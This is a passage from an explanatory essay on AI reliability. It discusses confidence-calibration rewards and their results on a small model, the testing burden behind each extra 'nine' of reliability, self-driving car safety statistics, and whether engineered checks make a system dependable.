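If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence scores $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ on average, while one that states 60% scores $0.6 - 0.24 = 0.36$. More generally, a model that states its confidence accurately scores $p^2$ on average for an answer with probability $p$ of being right. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability accurately. If the reward depended only on calibration, a model could get the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

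Damani and colleagues trained one version of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the usual reward and another with the new one. They did this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, so lower is better.

| Test | Accuracy, usual → new reward | Calibration error, usual → new reward |
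|---|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Other subjects, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Other subjects, after mathematics training | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |

Accuracy barely changed, but calibration improved a great deal. Discrimination on HotpotQA also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model did more than lower its confidence on every answer. The improvement also helped with voting, where weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave more accurate results than a simple majority.

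The method has limits. On subjects outside its training, the model's confidence was still off by more than 20 percentage points on average, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. One variant, which was first trained on written examples of how to analyse uncertainty, was better calibrated on these subjects, but its accuracy on them fell to 43.8%. These results also come from one small model.

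### The cost of another nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. When errors are independent, voting adds nines easily. If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of one more vote cuts the error rate about a hundredfold, which adds two nines. But if all the answers share a blind spot that affects one question in 1,000, voting can't raise reliability above 99.9%. To go further, someone has to find and fix that blind spot, then look for others that affect only one question in 10,000. This is a good reason to expect, as Rabanser and colleagues do, that each further nine will be about as hard to reach as the last.

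Proving that a system has reached a given number of nines also takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a system fails less often than a rate $f$, testers need about $3/f$ trials in a row without a failure. Showing 99% reliability therefore takes about 300 trials, 99.9% takes 3,000 and 99.999% takes 300,000. Pan and colleagues warn that this evidence may no longer be valid once a developer changes the model, prompt or tools, so testers may have to repeat much of the work.

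This problem is extreme for self-driving cars. In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, applied the same arithmetic to a fleet of them. The United States had about one road death for every 92 million miles driven, so the fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, compared its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. It reported 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. This is encouraging, though the company took part in the analysis and the data are now nearly two years old. The distance was also too short to show much about deaths, because human drivers would have been expected to cause fewer than one over that many miles.

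Waymo's methods resemble the remedies for language models. The cars combine cameras, radar and laser sensors, which tend to fail in different conditions, and they can request help from remote staff when a situation is unclear. They also drive only in areas the company has prepared for. A driverless taxi can therefore be very reliable without being generally intelligent. A general-purpose agent can also use several kinds of checks and request help, but limiting it to situations its developers have prepared for would make it less general.

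### Whose intelligence makes the system dependable?

A sceptic could say that these systems work only because someone else supplied what the model lacked, and this is partly true of the million-step result. GPT-4.1 mini didn't have to find the strategy or decide how to divide the task, and planning is part of general intelligence on almost any definition. The result therefore shows that engineers can build a dependable system from an unreliable model, but not that the model lacked only reliability.

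The objection is weaker against voting and Lean. Voting adds no knowledge of the subject, so it can only bring out an ability the model already has. Lean rejects faulty steps but doesn't suggest better ones, so OpenAI's model had to find the proofs itself. People depend on outside checks too. We don't think a pilot is less intelligent because she uses a checklist, though we expect her to notice problems that aren't on it.

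The training experiment is the hardest for the sceptic to explain. Researchers supplied the reward during training, but afterwards the model stated its confidence without outside help. Its accuracy had hardly changed, yet its confidence had become much more informative. This is good evidence that developers can improve at least one part of reliability separately from accuracy, though the smaller gains on unfamiliar subjects suggest that the model had only partly learned a general skill.

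One could test the sceptic's objection by giving a current model a long task and letting it call copies of itself, with no advice on how to organise the work. The model would have to divide up the task, use votes where its errors are likely to be random, and devise other checks where its copies might share a mistake. If it succeeded, its dependability would come from its own intelligence, much as the single-scale view predicts. If it succeeded only with an engineer's plan, that would support the sceptic's objection. The 20-disk puzzle would be a poor choice of task, because the model could solve it by writing a short program.
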